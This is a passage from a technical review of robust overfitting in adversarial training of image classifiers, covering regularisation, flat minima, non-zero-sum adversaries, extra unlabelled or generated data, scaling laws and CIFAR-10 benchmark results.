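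Each step in this model uses a new example, so there is no fixed training set to overfit. The model therefore can't be used to test whether regularisation that fades as the fit improves causes robust overfitting, though that seems possible.

### Matching the penalty to the attack

If adversarial training already penalises the dual norm, an additional penalty should probably use that norm too. The Rademacher bounds of Yin, Awasthi and their co-authors suggested this, but upper bounds can't establish which penalty gives the lowest error. In *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*, Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) calculated the errors directly for linear classifiers. They assumed Gaussian inputs, labels from a linear rule with or without noise, and a number of examples that grows in proportion to the dimension.

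The robust error is the sum of the clean error and the boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly but mislabels it once the adversary perturbs it. The clean error depends only on the angle between the learned weights w and the true ones. The boundary error also depends on the ratio of ‖w‖\* to ‖w‖₂.

Suppose the true rule uses only the first coordinate, and two classifiers both give it a weight of 1. One also gives a weight of 0.005 to each of 10,000 irrelevant coordinates, and the other gives a weight of 0.5 to a single irrelevant coordinate. The irrelevant weights have the same Euclidean norm in both classifiers, so without label noise both have a clean error of 14.8%. But ‖w‖₁ is 51 for the first and 1.5 for the second. If each coordinate can be perturbed by up to ε = 0.01, their robust errors are about 38% and 15%. A penalty on ‖w‖₁ strongly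 favours the second classifier, while a penalty on ‖w‖₂ doesn't distinguish between them.

Vilucchio and colleagues find that penalising the dual norm can considerably improve both robustness and accuracy, and that with little data the choice of norm matters more as ε grows. Ribeiro and colleagues see a similar pattern in models that fit the training data exactly. In their simulations, adding features made the smallest-norm fit more robust when the norm matched the attack. But for the exact fit with the smallest ‖w‖₂ under an ℓ∞ attack, their bound on the harm grows like the square root of the dimension. The best penalty must also depend on the true rule, because an ℓ1 penalty may push the learned weights away from a rule that uses every coordinate about equally.

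In linear classification, stopping gradient descent earlier has much the same effect as strengthening a penalty on the Euclidean norm of the weights. This is the wrong norm to penalise against an ℓ∞ attack, so the linear theory suggests that an ℓ1 penalty could do better than early stopping.

### Penalties and augmentation against early stopping

For deep networks, that suggestion failed in the experiments of Rice and colleagues. They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 and added one method at a time, using its best setting. Besides ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties on the weights, they tried three ways of varying or extending the training data:

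- Cutout hides a square patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and of their labels.
- Semi-supervised training adds 500,000 unlabelled photographs, which an ordinary classifier labels first.

| Method | Robust test error, best checkpoint | Robust test error, end of training | Rise (points) | Clean test error, best checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping alone | 46.7% | 46.9% (checkpoint chosen on held-out images) | 0.2 | 18.2% |
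| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6% | 53.0% | 4.4 | 15.4% |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4% | 55.2% | 8.8 | 14.9% |
| Cutout | 46.7% | 48.8% | 2.1 | 16.4% |
| Mixup | 46.3% | 49.1% | 2.8 | 19.0% |
| Semi-supervised | 40.2% | 47.1% | 6.9 | 17.2% |

None of the methods had a lower error at the end of training than early stopping alone. (The paper also gives a final error of 51.4% for the ℓ2 penalty, but the stated rise of 8.8 points fits 55.2%.) Penalties strong enough to prevent the rise brought training and test error together, but the robust test error was higher.

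The ℓ1 penalty's best checkpoint was worse than any other method's, even though the attack was ℓ∞. This doesn't contradict the linear theory, because a deep network has no single weight vector that multiplies the input. The adversary exploits how quickly the output changes with each pixel, and penalising the individual weights in every layer controls this only indirectly.

Semi-supervised training was the only method that clearly improved the best checkpoint. Its robust test error then rose by 6.9 points, but this rise is mostly noise, since the error fluctuated over a range of almost ten points even after the training error had levelled off. The best checkpoint's error of 40.2% is probably slightly too low because the checkpoint was chosen on the test set, but not by enough to explain a gain of 6.5 points. Some or all of that gain may come from the additional images, which would be an effect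 of data rather than regularisation.

### A smaller decline or a better network?

A method can reduce the decline in robustness between the best and last checkpoints without improving the best one. With cutout, robust error rises by 2.1 points, much less than with the ℓ2 penalty, but the best checkpoint is no better than that of plain adversarial training, so cutout adds no robustness for anyone who keeps the best checkpoint.

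Ending training early enough can prevent the decline. In the single-step training of Rice and colleagues, robust error reached a best value of 53.7% before robust overfitting set in. When they trained for only 50 epochs, with a learning rate that first rose and then fell, the network finished at 53.2% without a decline. With more epochs, robust overfitting returned.

Small improvements in the best checkpoint should also be treated with caution. Mixup lowered the best robust error by 0.4 points and the ℓ2 penalty lowered it by 0.3, but the sampling error from 10,000 test images is about 0.5 points. Lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.006 at epoch 100, instead of to 0.01, had a larger effect than either method, reducing the best error from 46.7% to 46.0%.

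Preventing the decline in robust accuracy still has some value because it makes the choice of checkpoint less important. A network that stays robust for longer could also end up more accurate on unperturbed images, since accuracy on those images often keeps improving late in training.

### Flat minima and smoothing

Several methods aim for a flat minimum, a region where small changes to the weights hardly raise the loss. In 2020 Dongxian Wu and colleagues proposed perturbing the weights as well as the images during training. Each step shifts the weights slightly in a direction that raises the loss, then trains the network using the gradient at the shifted weights.

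A single weight might have two minima, one with a loss of 0 and a curvature of 100, and the other with a loss of 0.02 and a curvature of 1. Shifting the weight by 0.1 raises the loss to 0.5 at the first minimum and to 0.025 at the second, so training against shifted weights favours the second.

Yu and colleagues used such shifts to keep small training losses from shrinking further. Under AutoAttack, this raised the robust accuracy of the best checkpoint by 2.7 points and nearly removed the decline. Their other method improved robust accuracy only under PGD, so such comparisons need a strong attack.

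It is unclear whether flatness itself reduces robust overfitting. Shifting the weights also keeps the training loss from getting very small, which may by itself reduce memorisation. Kim and colleagues' measurements are mixed, since the robust gap correlated with tolerance to weight noise but hardly at all with sharpness. Xu and Zhang's curvature-based account of the late decline gives more reason to expect flatness to matter.

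Weight averaging is a way to look for flat regions with less computation. It keeps a running average of the weights, which partly cancels the random jitter of individual updates. But it can't preserve an early peak in robust accuracy indefinitely. If each update contributes 0.1% to the average, the average mostly reflects the last 1,000 updates, or about two and a half epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. By the end of a 200-epoch run, the weights from that early peak contribute almost nothing to the average.

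Tianlong Chen and colleagues combined weight averaging with softer labels in 2021 and called the combination learned smoothing. The softer labels come from the predictions of other trained networks, so the network being trained doesn't have to become almost certain about every training image. In the experiment by Dong and colleagues, softer labels without weight averaging raised the best robust accuracy by 1.7 points and nearly removed the decline.

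Softer labels again reduced robust overfitting in the 2025 experiments of Wei and colleagues. Robustness still declined under plain adversarial training in Lee and Chung's 2026 experiments.

### Penalising sensitivity to the input

The Jacobian of a network is the table of all rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. For a linear model with one output, it is just the weight vector, so penalising the Jacobian is a closer match to the linear theory than penalising the weights of each layer. Wu and Li (2024), in *Adversarially robust generalization theory via Jacobian regularization for deep neural networks*, make this connection explicit. If the loss is nearly linear within the perturbation set, then for an ℓ∞ adversary and the usual cross-entropy loss,

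worst-case loss ≤ clean loss + ε‖J‖₁, approximately,

where ‖J‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of all entries of the Jacobian. For an ℓ2 adversary, they use the sum of the squared entries.

The linear approximation is least reliable where robust overfitting occurs. Tian and Mao found that late in training, the direction of an attack depends increasingly on its starting point, which could not happen if the loss were linear. Wu and Li found the original penalty too strong and weakened it, so the loss they minimise is not guaranteed to be an upper bound even when the approximation is good. In the run they plotted, it stayed above the loss under PGD.

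They also derive a bound on the Rademacher complexity of the loss that is proportional to the average Jacobian norm on the training set and to √(P/n), where P is the number of parameters and n is the number of training examples. This explains how the penalty could help on new data, but the bound is far too large to be useful. For the network in their ℓ∞ experiments, with about 110,000 weights, 1,000 training images and a Jacobian norm of 77, it is above 10,000.

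Those experiments used 1,000 MNIST images. At ε = 0.03, the strongest Jacobian penalty raised robust test accuracy from 70.3% to 88.7% and clean test accuracy from 89.5% to 92.8%. However, the baseline was an undefended network, not an adversarially trained one, and ε was a tenth of its usual value for MNIST. Wu and Li report results for the trained networks but not for the best checkpoints during training, so it is still unknown whether the penalty reduces robust overfitting.

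The gap between training and test accuracy can be misleading. In one of their ℓ2 results, a mild penalty raised robust test accuracy from 69.2% to 86.7%, but the robust generalisation gap grew from 12.6 to 13.3 points because training accuracy rose even more.

You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, penalise the change in the outputs directly. Let z be the network's class scores for the original image and Δ the change that the attack causes in them. The cross-entropy loss L curves by at most 1/2 in any direction, so

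L(z + Δ) ≤ L(z) + ⟨Δ, ∇L(z)⟩ + ¼‖Δ‖₂².

If the scores for two classes change from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the first class is correct, the loss rises from 0.13 to 2.13, and the bound gives 2.60. Minimising the right-hand side discourages large changes in the scores even when they don't change the predicted class. You and Lee report that this makes the loss smoother around the images and improves robustness. They developed the method for single-step training, whose main risk is catastrophic overfitting, so their results provide little evidence about robust overfitting under PGD. The inequality also holds only for the perturbation used to compute it, so it doesn't cover the worst perturbation if a weak attack misses it.

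### Giving the adversary a different goal

In ordinary adversarial training, the network minimises the same loss that the adversary maximises, which makes training a zero-sum game. Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, argue that this is a mistake. Cross-entropy is a sensible loss for the network because it is an upper bound on the classification error, up to a constant factor, so lowering it forces the error down. But the adversary can raise this upper bound without raising the error.

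For example, suppose an adversary can choose between two perturbations of an image with ten possible classes. The first gives the correct class a probability of 11%, one other class 9% and the rest 10% each. The second gives the correct class 49% and a wrong class 51%. Only the second causes a mistake. But the cross-entropy is 2.21 for the first and 0.71 for the second, so an adversary who maximises cross-entropy chooses the first.

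Robey and colleagues propose an adversary that maximises the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one, which is positive exactly when the network errs. It runs a separate attack for each wrong class, so ten classes require nine attacks per image instead of one, and keeps the most damaging perturbed image. The network then minimises its cross-entropy on that image. When used as a test-time attack on nine leading published networks, the method gave estimates of robust accuracy within 0.2 points of AutoAttack's.

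The networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. The table gives test accuracies against 40-step PGD and against APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size automatically and is part of AutoAttack.

| Training method | Clean, best checkpoint | PGD, best → last | APGD, best → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.7% | 45.9% → 39.5% | 44.4% → 42.6% |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.6% | 47.8% → 42.9% | 43.3% → 41.3% |
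| Non-zero-sum, 10 steps | 85.4% | 45.2% → 45.0% | 44.3% → 44.1% |
| Non-zero-sum, 20 steps | 82.1% | 49.2% → 48.7% | 45.3% → 45.3% |

With ten steps, the new method almost removes the decline. Its best checkpoint is no more robust than PGD training's, but its clean accuracy is 1.7 points higher. With 20 steps, the best checkpoint gains 0.9 points against APGD and loses 1.6 points of clean accuracy. This comparison isn't quite fair, because PGD training used only ten steps.

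The table's APGD accuracy for the last checkpoint of PGD training looks oddly high. It is three points above the accuracy under PGD, even though APGD is normally the stronger attack and gives lower accuracy at every best checkpoint. The APGD column therefore probably understates how much robustness PGD training loses, and so how much of that loss the new method prevents.

Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting is an artefact of giving the adversary the wrong loss. Their results fit this view but don't rule out others. Changing the adversary's goal also changes which perturbed images the network sees, and perhaps how closely it can fit them. If the new perturbations are harder to memorise, the explanations of Wang, Dong and their co-authors would also predict less overfitting. Softer labels and weight shifts also removed most of the decline while the adversary still maximised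 a conventional loss, so correcting the adversary's goal isn't the only remedy.

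## How far does more training data close the gap?

Rice and colleagues tried semi-supervised training, which improved robustness even though an ordinary, non-robust classifier had labelled the extra photographs. The Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues explains why such labels can be good enough for robust learning.

### Rough labels are enough

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, point out that learning to keep predictions stable around natural inputs shouldn't inherently require labels. In the Gaussian model, they use a method called self-training:

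1. Multiply each of the few labelled examples by its label and average the results, which gives a rough classifier.
2. Label the unlabelled inputs with the rough classifier.
3. Average the newly labelled inputs in the same way, and use the result as the final weights.

In the earlier case with 100 million coordinates, one labelled example was enough for a clean error of 0.003%, while 400 examples brought the robust error close to zero. A classifier built from that one example would label the other 399 inputs almost perfectly, so those inputs would not need to come with labels.

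Much less accurate labels also work if the learner has more inputs. If the rough classifier mislabels a share q of the inputs, right and wrong labels partly cancel, and the average is about (1 − 2q)θ plus the usual noise. The average still points in the right direction, but the learner needs 1/(1 − 2q)² times as many inputs for the same signal-to-noise ratio. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of the labels are wrong and nine times as many if a third are wrong. The mistakes also bias the average, because they occur where an input's noise lines up with the rough classifier's weights. But this bias has a length of at most 0.8σ, or 40 in the example, while θ has a length of 10,000.

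Carmon and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let n₀ be a number of labelled examples that gives a clean error of at most 1/3. When d/n₀ is large enough, a robust error of 0.1% takes either

- 4n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples, or
- n₀ labelled examples and 288n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones.

With these constants, which are probably not the best possible, self-training thus needs far fewer labels but 72 times as many inputs. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives a similar bound of order ε²√d unlabelled inputs. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) also finds that, with enough unlabelled data, robust generalisation in a Gaussian mixture can be almost as easy as ordinary generalisation. But the inputs must still be obtained, and the number needed grows like √d.

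Self-training also helps with the staircase. When the labelled data cover only the lower steps, the standard learner's straight line still predicts the right values on the upper steps. If we use that line to label some inputs on the upper steps, the adversarial learner can fit the whole staircase. In simulations by Raghunathan and colleagues, self-training gave a lower robust test error than standard or adversarial training alone.

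### Half a million extra photographs

CIFAR-10 is a labelled subset of 80 Million Tiny Images, a much larger collection in which most images belong to none of CIFAR-10's ten classes. Carmon and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise the ten classes and used its scores to select 50,000 new images for each. They labelled the new images with an ordinary network, then trained a second network on all 550,000 images, original and new, with the TRADES loss.

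At ε = 8/255, the second network had a robust accuracy of 62.5% under the strongest attack tested, compared with 55.4% for the original TRADES network. Clean accuracy rose from 84.9% to 89.7%. A network trained on the same images without an adversary reached 96.4% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The new photographs therefore improved robustness only when combined with adversarial training.

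Carmon and colleagues could measure how much labels matter on SVHN because its 531,000 extra training images are labelled. At ε = 4/255, robust accuracy was 75.3% without the extra images, 86.0% with the images but not their labels, and 86.4% with both. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* reports a similar result for CIFAR-10. Adding unlabelled images to 4,000 labelled ones raised robust accuracy by 21.7 points, more than 95% of the gain from adding the same number of labelled images.

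In another test, Carmon and colleagues kept only 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 labels and still beat adversarial training with all 50,000. The method needs somewhat more labels than this result suggests, because the classifier that selected the extra images was also trained on labelled examples of the ten classes.

The gains diminish as the data grow. The first 100,000 unlabelled images gave about half the improvement of all 500,000, although Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning problems make this trend hard to measure. The gains also depend on how relevant the data are. In the Gaussian model, if only half of the unlabelled inputs carry signal, the average shrinks to θ/2 and the learner needs four times as many inputs in total. On CIFAR-10, a set in which half the images were random still improved robustness noticeably. Altering the existing images with cutout or a more elaborate augmentation method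 gave essentially no improvement.

### Generated images and scaling laws

Researchers next turned to image generators, which can supply any number of training images. By 2023 they were using up to 50 million generated images for CIFAR-10, and Zekai Wang and colleagues had reached a robust accuracy of 70.69%. These generators usually learn from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so if the generated images help, adversarial training on the photographs alone must have left some of the information in those photographs unused.

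Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how robustness depends on scale. They adversarially trained Wide ResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, showing almost every image only once. They judged the quality of the images by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero for a perfect match. One of their formulas for the loss on perturbed test images is

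loss = E + A/Nᵘ + B/Dᵛ,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are fitted constants. Larger networks shrink the second term and more images shrink the third, but neither affects the floor E. Better images lower both E and B. For one of the better generators, with an FID of 1.76, the fitted floor is 0.56. For a perfect generator it would be 0.48 according to this formula, or 0.52 according to a more flexible one.

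Training a network of size N on D images takes about 7,822·N·D arithmetic operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a larger network must train on fewer images. With good images, the best use of 100 times more computation is to increase both at nearly the same rate, to a network about nine times as large and about 11 times as many images. With images from the worst generator, which had an FID of 35.5, the best split is a network 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as many images.

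By this standard, earlier networks were too large for their training sets. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation as Wang's record-setting network to train one less than a third of the size on more images, and it reached 71.59%. Their best network, with a larger budget and 300 million different generated images, reached 73.71%. Another network, trained without any real photographs, reached 71.7%.

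The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90%, even with a perfect generator and unlimited computation. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many as the best network used. This prediction is very uncertain because the largest runs behind the fit used only about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations. All of them also used one family of architectures, so a different kind of network could level off at a different accuracy.

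### Images that people misread

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that part of the limit comes from the attacks, because a perturbation can make an image unrecognisable. AutoAttack fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 were invalid. In 39% of those, at least two of the three people made the same mistake as the network.

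If people classify the other 7,371 images perfectly, their average accuracy on the whole perturbed test set is 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for several reasons:

- The raters were only three people, all from the research team.
- Their accuracy on these images was 25% lower with the perturbations than without. This implies that they also misread more than a tenth of the unperturbed versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their mistakes.
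- AutoAttack chose the perturbations to fool the network. Perturbations chosen to fool people might have lowered their accuracy further.

Limits on what people can recognise may also not apply to classifiers. Bhagoji and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 classes were very well separated when the change to each colour value was limited, so a classifier might find information in a perturbed image that a person can't see.

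Removing the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The network still fails on 1,902 images that people can mostly recognise, so invalid images account for a little over a quarter of its errors. Bartoldson and colleagues also have preliminary evidence that attacks during training produce invalid images, which supports Dong and colleagues' argument that adversarial training makes some labels wrong.

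Robust networks also disagree with people about images that people find fairly clear. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, generated 1,008 images, each designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers choose different classes. Sixty people then chose between the two classes. The other participants' majority answer predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each of the four classifiers tested predicted it about 50% of the time.

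The 50% average follows from the design, since exactly one of the two classifiers agrees with any given answer. Better evidence comes from 17 other robust classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. These images came from a generator rather than from small perturbations of photographs, so the result doesn't show how many adversarial errors are due to ambiguity, but it does make ambiguity a less likely explanation for most of them.

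### Benchmark figures

The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, gives its leading results as of July 2026:

- 75.28% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, with a clean accuracy of 93.6%;
- 62.12% on ImageNet at ε = 4/255, with a clean accuracy of 78.80%.

Both results and the newest leaderboard entries date from 2024, so better networks may exist elsewhere. Both results also use MeanSparse, which modifies a network after training. The CIFAR-10 leader has the same architecture as the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues, and its 1.6-point advantage probably required no additional images.

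The table shows how robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose before that. The figures up to 2020 come from an early version of the RobustBench leaderboard, in *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*.

| Network | Added training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | none | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| TRADES, 2019 | none | 84.9% | 53.1% |
| Carmon and colleagues, 2019 | 500,000 photographs | 89.7% | 59.5% |
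| WideResNet-70-16, October 2020 | none | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| WideResNet-70-16, October 2020 | yes | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million generated | 93.7% | 73.7% |

Ordinary networks trained on very large data sets also become more robust, but to different attacks. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 image models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. The attacks were random perturbations, geometric masks, inserted objects, image corruptions and changes of artistic style. A tenfold increase in data was associated with a 3.2-point drop in the attacks' success rate. By this estimate, the 18,000-fold increase from the smallest data set to the largest lowers the success rate from 36% to 23%.

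A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a much larger fall of 13.4 points. The two effects are hard to separate because larger models also tended to have more training data. Careful selection of images seemed to matter more than their number. The most robust model came from DINOv2, a family of models trained on a curated collection. Models trained on about 155 times as much data came close but did not match it. None of these attacks searches a ball of radius ε for the worst perturbation. Against attacks that do, the extra photographs used by Carmon and colleagues gave an ordinary network no robustness.

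### When more data hurts

In some simple models, more training data makes an adversarially trained classifier worse on unperturbed ("clean") inputs. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) studies this classifier's clean test loss. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap Between Adversarially Robust and Standard Models* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies the difference between that loss and the clean test loss of an ordinarily trained classifier. Neither paper shows that more data raises error on adversarially perturbed inputs.

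Both papers use two Gaussian clusters with means μ and −μ and a linear classifier whose weights lie between −W and W. The loss is the negative of the margin. Let u be the average of the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. The worst-case training loss is −⟨w, u⟩ + ε‖w‖₁, so adversarial training gives coordinate i a weight of magnitude W if |uᵢ| is above ε and zero if it is below.

Suppose there is one coordinate, with mean 1 and standard deviation 2, and W = 1. If ε = 1.5, the adversary can more than cancel the mean. The table shows the average margins on new data.

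| Training examples | Clean margin | Worst-case margin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | −0.46 |
| 4 | 0.30 | −0.17 |
| 16 | 0.16 | −0.08 |
| 100 | 0.01 | about 0 |

With few examples, u often exceeds 1.5 by chance, so the learner uses a coordinate that helps on clean inputs but does harm under attack. With more examples, the learner drops the coordinate because it is too weak to survive the attack. This improves performance under attack, which is the goal of adversarial training, but makes the classifier worse on clean inputs.

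Chen, Min and colleagues prove that if ε exceeds the mean in every coordinate, the clean gap between the two kinds of training keeps growing towards a limit. If ε is smaller, the gap grows at first and later shrinks to zero. When all coordinates have mean μ and standard deviation σ, it grows at least until the number of examples reaches

max{ 1.5, 2·ln( 1/(1 − ε/μ) ) } · (σ/μ)².

For ε = 0.9μ, this is about 18 examples if σ = 2μ, but about 46,000 if σ = 100μ.

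Min and colleagues describe three regimes for the clean loss. More data always lowers the loss when the adversary is weak, and beyond some point always raises it when ε is above μ. In the middle regime, where ε is slightly below μ, the loss falls, rises and falls again. The proof for this middle regime has an error. When |uᵢ| is below ε, its formula sets the coordinate's weight to W or −W, with the sign opposite to uᵢ, but the best weight is zero. With the correct weight, the clean loss falls steadily for every ε below μ, so the middle regime disappears. The result for ε above μ still holds. The same formula in the other paper only doubles the gap, so that paper's conclusions about when the gap grows and shrinks also hold.

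There is still some evidence for a middle regime in other models. When Min and colleagues simulated classification error instead of the linear loss, with μ = σ = 1 and ε between 0.7 and 1, the clean error rose and then fell as training data increased. For a support vector machine, also a linear classifier, more data already increased the clean loss at ε = 0.7.

They also prove that more data always hurts in an artificial problem where each positive point lies 2μ directly above a negative one and ε is greater than 2μ. To be robust at one point, the classifier has to mislabel the point opposite it. An adversary this strong can move an input onto a point of the other class, which shouldn't normally be possible with photographs at the usual radii.

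Individual features of photographs may still be weak enough for an adversary to erase, but in practice clean accuracy has risen with more data. On SVHN, the extra unlabelled images raised it from 94.7% to 97.1%, and Raghunathan and colleagues found that the gap in clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew. Peng and Yang described a different exception, the curse of sample size, in which robust error itself grows with more data because the estimator fits noisy labels exactly.

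### How much of the problem is a shortage of data?

Enough data almost completely closes the robust generalisation gap in the narrow sense. A network that sees each image only once can't memorise the images, so it should do about as well on its training images as on new ones from the same generator. But this doesn't make the network robust, and the best network of Bartoldson and colleagues still fails on 26% of test images under attack. With so much data, overfitting is no longer the main problem, because the network would also fail on many perturbed training images.

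The two WideResNet-70-16 networks from October 2020 give the clearest estimate of how much extra images help. Adding data raised robust accuracy by 8.7 points, from 57.1% to 65.8%, which closed a fifth of the gap to 100%. By 2024, almost two fifths of that gap had closed, but larger networks and a better balance between network size and data also contributed. Some of the improvement also comes from better use of the original photographs, since generated images usually derive from them.

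The choice of network can matter as much as the data. Reznik and colleagues list four classifiers trained adversarially on ImageNet. The classifiers' robust accuracy at ε = 4/255 ranges from 42.2% for a ResNet-101 with 45 million parameters to 62.3% for a Swin-L, a transformer with 197 million. The ResNet also had a shorter training schedule, so size and architecture don't explain the whole 20-point difference.

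The scaling law gives a rough breakdown of the remaining loss on CIFAR-10. When computation is split optimally between network size and data, the terms A/Nᵘ and B/Dᵛ are in the ratio v to u. With the fitted exponents, 48% of the loss above the floor comes from limited network size and 52% from limited data. More data alone could therefore remove only about half of that loss and would not lower the floor. Better generators would lower the floor somewhat, but removing the 7 points of error from unreadable images would require a different attack or a different way of scoring.
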